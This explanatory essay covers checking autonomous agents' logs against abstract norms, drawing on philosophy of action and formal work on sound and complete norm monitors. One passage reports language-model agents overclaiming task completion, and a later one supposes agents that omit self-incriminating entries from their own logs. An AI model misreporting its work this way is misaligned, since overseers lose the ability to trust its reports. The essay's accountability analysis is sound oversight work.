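# Judging from records of behaviour whether autonomous agents met their norms

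## Recorded actions, abstract norms and the gap between them

Delivery robots, self-driving cars and software agents that book travel or edit files all act without a person approving each step. People still hold these systems to norms, which may come from the law, professional ethics or the organisation that runs the machine. Most of these systems log what they do, so the log is a natural place to check whether they met the norms. This check is difficult because logs record positions, switch states and commands, whereas the norms are expressed in terms like privacy, consent and due care.

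Suppose a hospital has a delivery robot that works at night, and one of the robot's rules is "respect patients' privacy". A ward manager reads in the log that at 02:13 the robot opened the door of room 12 with its camera on. The log records no consent from the patient. Did the robot comply with the rule?

The log does not contain the word "privacy", and it still would not if the hospital also recorded the angle of the door, the camera's resolution and the light level in the room. The robot also has no command called "invade privacy" that a programmer could have switched off. Grossi and Dignum make the same point about a ban on age discrimination in *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions*. In a logic of obligations and prohibitions, the ban is written F(discriminate(x, y, age)), where F stands for "it is forbidden that". A designer who read the formula literally would have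 to block an action named "discriminate", and no agent is likely to have an action by that name.

Lawmakers write abstract norms because, as Grossi and Dignum explain, such norms cover many situations and can stay the same for years, though someone must later work out what they cover. They give the example of a Dutch regulation that allows "personal data" about suspects to go into a police register for serious crime. A model regulation for that register lists the kinds of data, including financial and corporate data and data about nationality. For another kind of police register, something else can count as personal data. An engineer therefore cannot look up the meaning of the abstract term once and reuse it everywhere. Similarly, a camera in a patient's doorway at night may well need different treatment from the same camera in the hospital lobby at noon.

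Getting from the log to a judgement on the robot takes four steps:

1. The record. The door of room 12 opened at 02:13, the camera was on, and there is no consent entry. The time-ordered record of an agent's actions, and of the circumstances in which it acted, is its trace.
2. The description. Someone decides what the recorded events amount to in the terms that the norm uses, for instance "the robot filmed a patient without consent".
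3. The verdict on the norm. Under that description, the robot violated the norm or fulfilled it, or the norm did not apply.
4. The judgement on the agent. Someone decides whether the robot, or the people behind it, had a good reason, who should answer for the event and what should change.

A mistake can enter at any of these points. If the door sensor was faulty, the record is wrong. If the camera was pointing at the floor, the record is accurate, but the description "filmed a patient" is wrong. If the patient had called for help, that may have overridden the norm. If a nurse had typed the wrong room number, the robot may still have violated the norm, but it would be odd to blame the robot.

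The step from record to description is easy to underrate because it often happens before any checking starts. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a language-model verifier that can check a trace against a thousand rules in about two seconds. Pitis and colleagues restrict it to questions specific enough for a human auditor to answer from the trace alone. An auditor could check whether a chatbot's reply cites the regulation it applies, but "Does the reply comply with all relevant securities regulations?" would first have to be split into smaller questions. Similarly, "Did the robot respect the patient's privacy?" would have to be replaced by a question such as "Does a consent entry for room 12 precede the opening of the door?" The verifier can answer that question, but whether it is a fair stand-in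 for privacy depends on the translation, as Pitis and colleagues acknowledge.

### Facts, rules and verdicts

The door opened at 02:13. This is a brute fact, because one can state it without mentioning the privacy policy. The robot entered without consent. This is an institutional fact, because consent exists only where a system of rules counts a signature or a spoken "yes" as consent. In *The Background of Constitutive Rules* (2018), a special issue of the journal *Argumenta*, the philosopher John Searle, who made these terms familiar, contrasts the distance from the Earth to the Sun, a brute fact, with his own professorship, an institutional one. For judging a robot, the contrast can be relative to the rules at issue. The number 12 on the door is also a hospital convention, but it can be treated as a brute fact here because it does not depend on the privacy policy.

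A counts-as rule, also called a constitutive rule, links brute facts to institutional ones and has the form "X counts as Y in context C". The hospital might have a rule that opening the door of an occupied room with a camera on counts as observing the patient, in the context of its privacy policy. Searle notes that the Y of one rule can serve as the X of another. Under a second rule, observing a patient without consent might count as intruding on the patient's privacy. Only this second rule contains the word used in the norm.

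A regulative norm obliges, forbids or permits something, as "robots must not intrude on patients' privacy" does. Counts-as rules and regulative norms together make up a normative system, such as a traffic code or the hospital's whole privacy policy. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) codes a miniature one in which signing a contract makes someone an employee, and an employee may enter the office. *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management* (de Brito, Hübner and Boissier, 2019) uses the example of an auction, where the norms concern bids and payments, not raised hands or banknotes. A program that applies those norms works from the institutional description, so an error in a counts-as rule carries over into the verdict.

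Most of the rules involved are defeasible, so their conclusions hold unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats them. In Grossi and Dignum's example, signing form 32 counts as consenting to organ donation under Spanish transplant regulations, but signing it under threat does not. Suppose the patient in room 12 had pressed the emergency button at 02:12. The hospital could hold that answering an emergency call does not count as an intrusion, or that the robot did intrude but the rules permit intrusion in an emergency. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on norm-following agents, allows both treatments. A counts-as rule can carry a condition, so that leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as theft provided that the person is not the shop's manager. Alternatively, a special permission can defeat the norm itself. Both treatments clear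 the robot, but only under the second does the hospital admit that the robot intruded on the patient.

In defeasible reasoning, one more log entry can overturn a conclusion that followed correctly from all the earlier ones. A verdict is therefore only as well supported as the assumption that no relevant entry is missing.

An obligation or prohibition that was in force can be judged violated or fulfilled. A norm may also have been inactive, as the privacy norm would be if room 12 had no patient in it. Or it may be undecided, as when nobody can yet say at 02:14 whether the robot will meet a duty to delete its footage within a day. The verifier of Pitis and colleagues returns "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and they point out that "not applicable" covers both a rule whose precondition failed and a rule that applies but cannot be judged from the trace. The distinction matters because the ward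 manager need not investigate further if the log shows that room 12 was empty, but someone should ask who was in the room if the log does not record it.

### What accountability adds

An agent complies when its conduct matches the norm. Accountability involves an accountor, which gives an account of its conduct, and an accountee, which has the right to demand that account and judge it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys definitions from policy-making, sociology, management and computer science, and finds broad agreement that the accountee may ask for an account, question it and then impose a sanction or some other remedy. In the hospital, a verdict of "violated" would not by itself prompt any questions, whereas a privacy officer acting as accountee could ask why the robot opened that particular door, learn that the dispatch system had listed the room as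 empty, and ask who maintains the list.

A remedy does not require a finding of fault. Cranefield and Oren imagine a contractor who followed every safety regulation and has no case to answer, but the tribunal still recommends extra precautions to prevent a repeat of the accident. Likewise, the privacy officer could clear the robot and its makers but still order that cameras be turned off before any bedroom door opens.

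### Checking afterwards, during operation and in advance

The ward manager checks the night's complete trace afterwards. A program could instead read the events as they arrive and halt the robot at the door. Both are monitors, meaning that they read a trace and report whether the agent violated its norms. An engineer could also prove, before the robot enters the ward, that its control program can never issue the command to open a bedroom door while the camera is on.

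These methods support different conclusions. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling software agents, adopts the point from older literature on run-time verification that a monitor judges only the run it observes. A log that shows no violations last night is therefore weak evidence about tonight. A proof covers every run, but only of the design as the engineer modelled it, and only for the property the engineer formalised. If "door opens while camera is on" is a poor rendering of "intrudes on privacy", proving that the first never happens does not show that the agent respects privacy.

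A monitor running during operation has a shorter trace to evaluate. The one in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) re-evaluates every safety property after each new event. If the result is "violated", the system pauses the agent, rolls back the action or escalates. If it is "inconclusive", the system advances a watchdog counter and carries on. Some of the inconclusive cases will be resolved by morning, perhaps because a nurse filed a consent form at 02:40 that the patient had signed before midnight. The manager can then take into account a form that was unavailable to the live monitor, but can no longer stop the robot.

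The same rule can be used to enforce a policy while an agent runs and to audit the agent's record afterwards. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy in three versions: one in Python that enforces it while the agent runs, one that an outside auditor can run on a stored trace, and one in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Automatic tests check whether the Python version finds the same violations as each of the others on generated traces. If it does, an auditor knows that the rule in the file is the one that was in force, but the tests don't check whether the policy was a good account of the norm.

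Checking designs in advance is long established in construction, where software verifies a building's plans once, before work begins, as Ghoroghi notes in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026). Agents that make decisions every day also need continuous checks on their behaviour. Ghoroghi distinguishes detecting violations from making them impossible, and adds that blocking a command does not guarantee the state of the world that the norm is about. A room may still drift past its temperature limit after the system refuses a bad heating command. Likewise, an interlock could keep the robot from opening any door while its camera runs, but a patient could still open the door from inside while the robot is passing and filming.

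### Why "ground truth" is an ambitious name for a log

Engineers score a system against reference data they call "ground truth". A log is an obvious source of such data, but each entry is only a statement about an event. Searle distinguishes a fact from the statement of the fact, and the philosopher Barry Smith pressed a related distinction against him in their exchange, *The Construction of Social Reality*. Searle had written that a blip on a computer disk can be money. Smith answered that the blip seems to represent money, and that Searle was confusing a record with the thing recorded. Similarly, "Door 12 opened" is what the software wrote when a sensor changed state. If the sensor sticks, the entry is false but looks exactly like a true one. Ghoroghi raises the same concern about computer models meant to check building systems, since sensor drift and calibration errors affect those models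 too.

Missing entries are more misleading than false ones. De Brito and colleagues evaluate norms under a closed-world assumption, which treats anything absent from the description as false, and they assume "reliable interfaces" between the world and the institution. Those assumptions are reasonable for an auction run entirely in software. In the hospital, an evaluator who relied on them would infer from "the log has no consent entry" that "the patient did not consent", when the patient may have consented by nodding to a nurse.

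Tamper-evident storage protects a log well against later edits, but it does not ensure that the sensor readings were correct or that the software recorded everything that mattered. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* relies on an append-only, tamper-evident event store and concludes that the monitor therefore has "a complete, trustworthy record of agent behavior", which does not follow.

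Some entries are also the agent's own claims about what it did. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, ran seven language models as agents on 87 tasks and found that the agents claimed to have finished 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than their work passed the official tests. A line in the robot's log reading "privacy protocol followed" would deserve similar suspicion, and much more than the line about the door.

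The term is even more ambitious when the reference data are themselves verdicts. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for detecting violations of eight platform norms in a chatbot's transcripts. Under its rubric, a violation must be clear and substantive, and must be judged only from the content of the chatbot's responses. Such verdicts may be the best reference available for norms of this kind, but scoring a live monitor against them measures only how far two readers agree on whether a transcript shows a violation, and both may have made the same mistake.

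## What the record of an agent's actions contains and leaves out

The ward manager's log is enough to raise a question about privacy but not to settle it, because it doesn't show who was in room 12 or why the robot went there. Before the robot starts work, someone has to choose what it will record, because nobody can find out later what its orders were at 02:13 unless it recorded them.

### What belongs in a trace

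Cranefield and Oren list what an agent should keep for each task if it may later have to account for its conduct: the relevant state of the world at each decision point, the options it considered, the option it took and why, and the results it observed. The list leaves out the agent's general components, such as its planning method and library of plans.

A fictional earthquake scenario shows why the record should include the agent's state at decision points. A supply robot runs into an obstacle that is missing from its map and delivers hours late. The operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allow a request only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator then lowers the threshold to one hour. If the robot had not recorded the map's age, the operator could not have told whether it had followed a bad rule or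 ignored a good one.

Later in the same scenario, a mapping drone crashes on a cold day because its battery check did not account for temperature. If the drone logged only the inputs to its own decisions, the record would not include the temperature, so the operator would lack the fact that the check had missed. Cranefield and Oren accept that accountor and accountee may disagree about what is relevant. They also leave open how detailed the record should be and how often an agent should check on events outside its control. They suspect that there may be no provably correct answer, in which case an organisation would have to set its own norm for what the record contains.

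Privacy is a reason to record less. Cranefield and Oren mention agents that work for several parties at once, where a record kept for one party may expose another. In the hospital, the best evidence that the robot's camera pointed at the floor is the footage, but storing footage from bedrooms is a risk to privacy. The manager could answer most of the question from a log of the camera's angle, which contains no pictures of anyone.

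Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, propose that an engineer draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects and log only the variables that bear on who caused the outcome. For example, the colour of the self-driving Uber car that fatally struck a pedestrian in 2018 presumably had no bearing on the accident.

Their method gives a less obvious answer for a drone that crashes in bad weather when its pilot had no permission to fly in it. In their graph, the weather influences the pilot, the permission influences take-off, and the weather and permission together determine the legal visibility limit. Because both arrows point into the limit, the route through it creates no statistical connection between the pilot and take-off unless the analyst holds the limit fixed. Kacianka and colleagues conclude that the log needs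 only the pilot's decision, the take-off, the flight and the crash.

Those entries may be enough to work out whether the pilot caused the crash, but not whether the pilot had the right to fly. That depends on the weather and the permission, and the causal analysis drops both entries. So an engineer who wants to check norms should start from the terms of the norm and use a causal graph only to add entries.

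### Recorders for robots and cars, and the EU's logging duty

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box" which, like an aircraft's flight data recorder, would continuously store sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) cites it as a way to reconstruct a decision after a problem arises, and distinguishes this from reading the robot's design documents and from extracting an explanation from the robot itself. A black box in the hospital's robot could show that the dispatch system had listed room 12 as empty, which the door log doesn't record.

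The law already requires recorders in some cars, but they store much less. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed within a lane. It requires a data storage system that logs certain events with a time stamp, including switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, the start of an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision. Investigators can use these entries to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. They could not use them to check whether the car kept a safe distance throughout its journey, because the entries do not continuously record the gap to the car in front.

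A list of an agent's actions can also leave out the circumstances that matter most. In the Uber case, as Kacianka and colleagues recount, the developers had disabled the car's collision avoidance function because it interfered with the computer control. An investigator would need a record of the car's configuration to discover this, because the log of the journey would show only that the car failed to brake.

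Article 12 of the EU's AI Act is broader and less specific. It requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on the market and oversee its operation. The article sets minimum entries, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Providers of other systems have to work out for themselves which events are relevant, a question that Cranefield and Oren leave open.

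As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. It belongs to Chapter III of the Act, and an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of that chapter's obligations for high-risk systems. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, the postponed obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

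According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary on the amendment, machinery no longer falls under the Act's full high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add the high-risk requirements to the EU's machinery regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Many robots, including delivery robots that count as machinery, would therefore get any logging duty from that regulation.

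### When a monitor is sound and when it is complete

Every record leaves out some facts, however good the recorder. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) gives a precise account of which verdicts the remaining facts can support. It defines a run as a full, state-by-state history of the system, and a norm as the set N of runs that comply with it. When run r takes place, the monitor's observations are compatible with a set of runs, m(r). This set contains only r if the monitor is perfect, but for most monitors it contains other runs as well.

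The verdict depends on what the runs in m(r) have in common:

- If all of them violate the norm, the monitor reports a violation.
- If all of them comply, it reports compliance.
- If some violate and some comply, it cannot decide.

A monitor is sound for a norm if it reports a violation only when one occurred, that is, if r lies outside N whenever m(r) and N have no run in common. It is complete if it reports every violation, that is, if m(r) and N have no run in common whenever r lies outside N. Both properties depend on the norm. A roadside device that measures speed may be complete for a speed limit at that spot but useless for a rule about seat belts.

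Soundness is fairly easy to get. If the run that really took place is always in m(r), then a monitor that waits until every run in m(r) is a violation can't make a wrongful accusation, because the real run is one of them. Completeness is harder. Bulling and colleagues consider two cars that approach a bottleneck from opposite sides and must not be on it together. A monitor that checks only whether the car from the left gets across before the car from the right misses the case in which both enter together and leave together. (Their runs are also infinite, and no finite record can settle some norms about infinite runs.)

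*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives an example in which a history that complies with a norm and one that violates it produce the same log. A car must not exceed 60 mph on a stretch of road. It can travel only at 60, 70 or 80 mph, and the speed camera registers only whether its speed is above 70. The log is therefore the same for a car that keeps to the limit at 60 and one that breaks it at 70.

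| Actual speed | Camera's record | Correct verdict | Monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | not above 70 | fulfilled | undecided |
| 70 mph | not above 70 | violated | undecided |
| 80 mph | above 70 | violated | violated |

This monitor is sound but incomplete, because it never flags a driver who kept to 60 but misses every driver who did 70. A better program would not help, because its input would be the same at 60 and at 70. It could treat "not above 70" as a violation and flag drivers who kept to 60, or treat it as compliance and miss those who did 70. The ward manager has the same problem if room 12 may have been empty, because the log has the same two entries whether a patient was asleep in the bed or nobody was there.

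Bulling and colleagues call a wrongful accusation a "false negative", while Alechina and colleagues call it a false positive.

### Replacing the norm with one that the monitor can decide

A better camera would solve the problem. Where that is too expensive or impossible, Alechina and colleagues change the norm instead. The camera cannot always decide whether a driver has violated "do not exceed 60", but it can for "do not exceed 70". Anyone who violates the new norm also violates the old one, so nobody is penalised unfairly. Every driver at 70 escapes a penalty, but no other norm that the camera can decide without accusing innocent drivers misses fewer violations.

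The general method applies to norms with three parts: a condition that brings the norm into force, the thing it requires or forbids, and a deadline. The monitor can check each state only for a fixed set of properties. For each part of the norm, the method looks for the description closest to the original that uses only those properties. A narrow description covers only states that certainly fit the original, and a wide one covers every state that might.

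Weakening a prohibition means narrowing its condition and what it forbids, and widening its deadline so that it lapses sooner. Weakening an obligation means narrowing its condition and its deadline, and widening what counts as fulfilling it. Alechina and colleagues mention a university rule that lecturers must return feedback by a certain date. A program can't easily assess whether the feedback is any good, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text, so a lecturer who pastes in filler passes.

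The guarantee that no agent is penalised unfairly holds only if the assumptions that connect the observations to the norm are true. For example, if proper feedback always comes as a message with a grade, the lack of one proves a violation. But if lecturers may also give feedback in person, the program will wrongly flag some who gave proper feedback.

The method also takes exponential time in the worst case. A monitor with k yes-or-no questions can distinguish up to 2^k kinds of state, and Alechina and colleagues show that the problem itself is hard, so a much faster general method is unlikely. The running time hardly matters for a robot with ten yes-or-no sensors, since there are at most 1,024 combinations. The missed violations are a bigger worry, and they may increase once agents know about the approximation. Alechina and colleagues want agents to know which norms are actually in force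 so that they can decide rationally whether to comply, but a rational driver who knows about the camera may well drive at 70.

One can also strengthen a norm until the monitor can tell whether an agent has violated it. The monitor then catches every violation of the original norm but also flags conduct that the original allows. With the speed camera, a reading of "not above 70" could mean a speed of 70, so a stronger norm would have to forbid that reading as well as the higher one, and nobody could use the road without violating it.

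In the hospital, strengthening the norm looks like the better choice. Suppose the norm is "do not film a patient without consent" and the log does not record whether rooms are occupied. A weaker norm that the manager could check from the log would forbid nothing, because no combination of door, camera and consent entries guarantees that a patient was there. The manager could instead check a stronger norm, "do not open a bedroom door with the camera on unless there is a consent entry". The robot would lose some footage of empty rooms, which the hospital can probably do without.

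Alechina and colleagues consider only weakening a norm, because they do not want to punish agents unfairly. A stronger norm is less unfair if the hospital adopts it openly and designs the robot to follow it. But a breach of the stronger norm would not show that the robot broke the original one, since the room may have been empty.

### Inferring actions that nobody observed

In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) try to infer the unobserved actions without changing the norm or the cameras. In their example, three robots serve six offices, labelled a to f, and must not move into an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. Robot 1 starts in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e.

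In the first step, the cameras record only that robot 1 moves from a to b. In the second step, they record robot 3 leaving a, so it must have moved there from e in the first step. Robot 1 was in a at the start of that step, so robot 3's move was a violation, although no camera covered it. Robot 2's first move remains unknown, but from d it could go only to a or e, and both were occupied. Either move would have broken the norm, so the monitor can report a violation without knowing which one the robot made.

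Criado and Such simulated this in buildings of up to 500 offices with up to 250 robots. With cameras on 40% of the corridors, a monitor that used only the observed moves detected 31% of the violations, and one that also inferred missing moves detected 52%. With cameras on 80% of the corridors, they detected 78% and 95%. Those results come from a fast approximate method. An exhaustive search of all possible combinations of moves takes exponential time, so Criado and Such could run it only in small buildings, where the approximation did about equally well.

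The inference about robot 2 depends on the example's assumption that every robot moves at every step. If robot 2 could have waited in office d, the same footage would be consistent with it having broken no norm. Criado and Such also assume that only the agents' actions change the world. An investigator could infer much less in a hospital, where patients and nurses open doors too.

Their rules for reaching verdicts are useful even without the reconstruction. One observed action is enough to show that an agent violated a prohibition or fulfilled an obligation. Showing that it fulfilled a prohibition or violated an obligation takes a complete record of what the agents did. If the robot had a duty to obtain consent, a log with no consent entry therefore supports the verdict "unknown". It supports "violated" only if the manager has good reason to think that every consent reaches the log. These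 rules are more cautious than the closed-world assumption of de Brito and colleagues.

### Faulty, missing and forged entries

In the cases so far, the real history has always been among those compatible with the observations, but a faulty sensor can exclude it. Bulling and colleagues call a monitor with this fault incorrect and give a noisy camera as an example. If the camera records 80 for a car that was legally doing 60, every history compatible with the record contains a violation, and the monitor wrongly reports the driver for speeding.

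The engineer can restore soundness by allowing for the error. Suppose a camera's speed reading may be wrong by 10 mph in either direction, and cars still travel only at 60, 70 or 80. A reading of 80 then means the car was travelling at 70 or 80, and both violate the 60 limit. A reading of 70 could come from a car at any of the three speeds, so it no longer proves a violation. The monitor stops making wrongful accusations but misses more violations.

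Cross-checking sources can recover some of what is lost. Bulling and colleagues combine monitors by keeping only the runs that are compatible with all of them. Suppose a hospital requires exactly one of two robots to be on the ward. A sensor that tracks only one of the robots cannot show whether the rule is met, but two sensors, one for each robot, can together show this in every case. A single alarm that sounds when both robots are present would not be enough, because it is silent both when one robot is there and when neither is. An engineer should therefore store the separate readings and not just a merged result.

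Cross-checking can also expose a fault. If the door sensor records the robot in room 12 while the lift's log records it two floors below at the same time, at least one source must be wrong, though the contradiction alone does not show which. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence if they share a clock, a network or a software bug, because the same fault can make them all wrong.

A missing entry is ambiguous in a different way, because either nothing happened or the recorder was not working. Recorders can reduce the ambiguity by numbering their entries and by writing one at regular intervals even when nothing happens. Criado and Such's simulations of randomly generated scenarios suggest that recording inactivity has some value. Their monitors could always tell when an agent did nothing. A plain monitor that observed no other action still detected about 20% of violations in groups of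 up to five agents. It detected them when every agent was idle, because any obligation to act had then clearly gone unmet.

The usual protection against tampering is a chain of hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data change. Each log entry carries a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash, so an edited 02:13 entry would no longer match the hashes that follow. Someone who controls the whole file could recompute all the hashes, so the hospital should send the latest one to an outside party every minute or so. Comparing the log with the outside copy would then reveal any changes except those made to the last minute's entries.

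An attacker may also interfere with the machine without altering the log. Kacianka and colleagues describe a drone whose hidden attacker may influence both the pilot and the aircraft, so a record of only those two does not separate the pilot's contribution from the attacker's. An intrusion detection system can help, because its log serves as a stand-in for the attacker's actions, though it may miss some attacks. Securing the remote control can also help. If the attacker cannot affect it and the pilot has no other way to steer the drone, analysts can estimate the pilot's effect on the remote control and the remote control's effect on the drone, then combine the two. This method uses data from many flights, so an investigator of a single crash would also want the remote control's log of that flight.

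The most awkward case is an agent that writes its own log. Cranefield and Oren envisage agents that decide during a task what to store in case someone holds them to account, and expect them to plan around possible sanctions. An agent that does both has a motive to leave out whatever would count against it. Even without such a motive, an agent's claims about its own work can be false, as Li and colleagues found.

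The hospital can depend less on the robot's honesty if it installs an independent recorder, connected directly to the door controller and the camera's power supply, that the robot's software cannot write to. This recorder captures what the robot did and some of the circumstances, but not the options the robot considered or its justification for choosing one, which exist only inside the robot's software. For those the privacy officer still needs the robot's own log, and even an honest log of reasons may not reveal how the robot decided. But the officer can compare the two records where they overlap. If the robot's log shows the camera off at 02:13 and the independent recorder shows it on, the officer has good grounds to distrust the robot's stated reasons as well.

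## How one action can fall under several descriptions

Suppose the robot's own log and an independent recorder agree that it opened door 12 at 02:13 with its camera on. The privacy officer can describe the event as opening a door, filming a bedroom, waking a patient or intruding on the patient's privacy. Only the first description is in the record. Philosophers have debated since the 1950s what justifies moving from a description like the first to one like the last, and their answers affect what an evaluator has to check.

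### Anscombe's grocer

Anscombe (1958), in *On Brute Facts*, considers a customer who orders potatoes from a grocer, who delivers them and sends a bill. She argues that, given the institution of buying and selling, the customer's debt consists only in the order, the delivery and the bill. The institution has to exist for the customer to owe money, but "I owe the grocer money" does not describe the institution. Anscombe is answering a follower of Hume, who might object that nobody can get from what *is* the case to what the customer *owes*.

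Supplying the potatoes, in turn, consists in the grocer bringing them and leaving them. Anscombe therefore treats "brute" as a relative term. Carting potatoes to the house is brute relative to supplying them, supplying them is brute relative to the debt, and the debt is brute relative to whether the customer is solvent. Similarly, opening an occupied room with the camera on is brute relative to observing a patient, which is brute relative to intruding.

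The lower facts do not entail the higher one. If the order and delivery were a scene in an amateur film, the customer owes nothing, even if he later eats the potatoes. If the grocer arranged for a stranger to collect the potatoes soon afterwards, the grocer left them at the house but did not supply the customer with any. Anscombe argues that no list could cover all such circumstances, because for every special context one can imagine a further one that changes the conclusion again. Someone who adds "unless it was a scene in a film" will need to add "unless the film-makers really were buying the props", and so on.

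People still know whether they have received their potatoes. What ordinarily amounts to a sale is a sale unless a special context makes it something else, and nobody has to look for special contexts without a reason. If someone asks the customer to justify "he supplied me with potatoes", he need only mention the order and the delivery. Not every misfortune makes the context special. A customer who loses all his goods and goes to prison cannot pay, but he still owes the money. Similarly, a robot that loses its network connection may be unable to delete its footage on time, but that does not show that it had no duty to delete it.

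The privacy officer can therefore conclude from the door, camera and occupancy entries that the robot observed a patient, without first proving that nothing unusual happened. Anscombe adds that a special context is usually easy to discover, but this is truer of shopping than of events known only from a log. If staff were making a training video in room 12 with a colleague in the bed, anyone in the room would know, but the log could look the same as usual. The hospital needs a way for people to report exceptions that the log has no field for.

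### One act or several?

Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) classifies the ways a person can do one thing by doing another, a relation Goldman calls level-generation. The table gives three types with a hospital example of each, using definitions adapted from Löbner (2018), in *Cascades and grammar*.

| Type | What makes doing A also doing B | Example | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
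| Causal | A causes an event, and B is the act of bringing that event about | firing a gun, and thereby killing someone | opening the door, and thereby waking the patient |
| Conventional | a rule under which A counts as B in the circumstances | saying "Hi!", and thereby greeting someone | observing a patient without consent, and thereby intruding |
| Simple | the circumstances alone, without a further effect or a rule | jumping 18 feet, and thereby beating someone who jumped 15 | reaching room 12 at 02:13, and thereby getting there before the nurse |

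Each type calls for different evidence. To show that the robot woke the patient, the officer needs evidence of cause and effect, perhaps from a bed sensor that registered movement just after the door opened. To show that the robot got there before the nurse, the officer needs only the nurse's arrival time. But to show that observing the patient was an intrusion, the officer needs the privacy policy rather than more sensor data.

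Löbner also lists compound generation, in which several acts together make up a higher-level act. For example, holding a pen, moving it and pressing it on a surface together make up drawing. Logs often contain only the component acts. A door command, a camera switch and a change of heading may together amount to filming a patient, although none of them does so alone.

Causal generation differs from causation. The course notes *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) point out that flipping a switch causes the light to go on but does not cause the act of turning on the light. The agent also doesn't have to intend the generated act. If flipping the switch starts a fire, the person has set the house on fire, though not intentionally. Conventional generation may require intention, since a wave arguably isn't a greeting if the person waves only to distract someone. When a counts-as rule depends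 on intention, a record of movements cannot settle whether the rule applies.

Goldman held that flipping the switch and turning on the light are two acts. Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that they are one act under two descriptions, much as "the laptop" and "the computer on my desk" can refer to the same machine. Their view requires fewer acts and easily explains why flipping the switch and turning on the light are so closely related. Goldman's case rests on the principle that if two things are one, whatever is true of the first is true of the second. When John kills Smith by pulling a trigger, pulling the trigger causes the gun to go off, but it sounds wrong to say that killing Smith causes the gun to go off. John also kills Smith by pulling the trigger but does not pull the trigger by killing Smith, and nothing can have a one-way relation like this to itself.

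Someone who holds that there is only one act can reply that the killing consisted in pulling the trigger, so the killing did cause the gun to go off, however odd that sounds. *Actions and Events* takes a middle position, treating acts as distinct if causal generation links them but as one act if any of Goldman's other types of generation does.

The dispute between Davidson and Goldman matters to an evaluator only when counting violations. Suppose the hospital forbids both filming patients and intruding on their privacy, and its contract with the robot's supplier sets a penalty for each act that breaks a rule. On Goldman's theory the robot performed two such acts at 02:13, and on Davidson's it performed one. The hospital can avoid the problem by counting pairs of a logged event and a norm it violated. One door opening that violates two norms then counts as two violations on either theory.

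A verdict should also state the description it applies to. The hospital permits the robot to open doors and forbids it to intrude. If opening a particular door and intruding were one act, that act would be both permitted and forbidden unless each verdict stated its description.

### Searle's formula and its critics

Goldman's conventional generation relies on the same idea as Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C", from *Speech Acts* (1969). Searle recalls in *Human Social Reality and Language* that he thought one principle lay behind both games and speech: kicking a ball into a net counts as a goal, and making certain sounds counts as making a promise. In a 1995 book he applied the formula to institutions such as money and marriage. Tieffenbach explains that the Y term there refers to the same thing as the X term, but under an institutional description, which puts Searle closer to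 Anscombe than to Goldman. The thing fits that description because it has a function, such as serving as a medium of exchange. Lorini (2000) points out that the meaning of "constitutive rule" had by then changed from a rule that makes its object possible, as the rules of chess do, to a rule that assigns a function.

In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, Searle (1964) lists the conditions under which saying "I promise" is promising, but he ends the list with "and so forth" and admits that it is somewhat indefinite. So although the formula looks more exact than Anscombe's "normal circumstances", C may be hard to fill in completely. It is also unclear what kind of relation "counts as" is. Sileno, Boer and van Engers argue in *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* that neither a logical conditional nor a causal link fully captures it.

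Several critics doubt that constitutive rules differ in kind from regulative ones. Searle contrasts traffic with chess. People could drive before there was a rule about which side to drive on, but nobody could play chess without its rules. In *The Background of Constitutive Rules*, the legal theorist Jaap Hage uses theft to show that the two kinds overlap. One rule of Dutch criminal law defines theft, another prohibits it and a third empowers courts to punish it, and all three help constitute the practice of criminal law. Hage adds that a rule imposing a duty also creates that duty, and so guides behaviour only indirectly. Searle accepts some overlap, describing the US constitution as a system of constitutive rules within which the First Amendment regulates what Congress may do.

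Hage's discussion still offers a useful test, which is whether anyone can violate the rule. A driver on the wrong side of the road breaks a rule but is still driving, whereas a chess player who moves a bishop straight ahead has not made a valid move. This difference can decide a verdict. Suppose the hospital's policy requires a nurse to countersign every consent form, and the form for room 12 has only the patient's signature. If the requirement is part of what counts as consent, there was no consent and the robot intruded. If it is a duty on nurses, the patient did consent, so the robot did not intrude, but the nurse broke a rule. The wording "a nurse must countersign the form" fits both readings, so whoever writes the policy should specify which it means.

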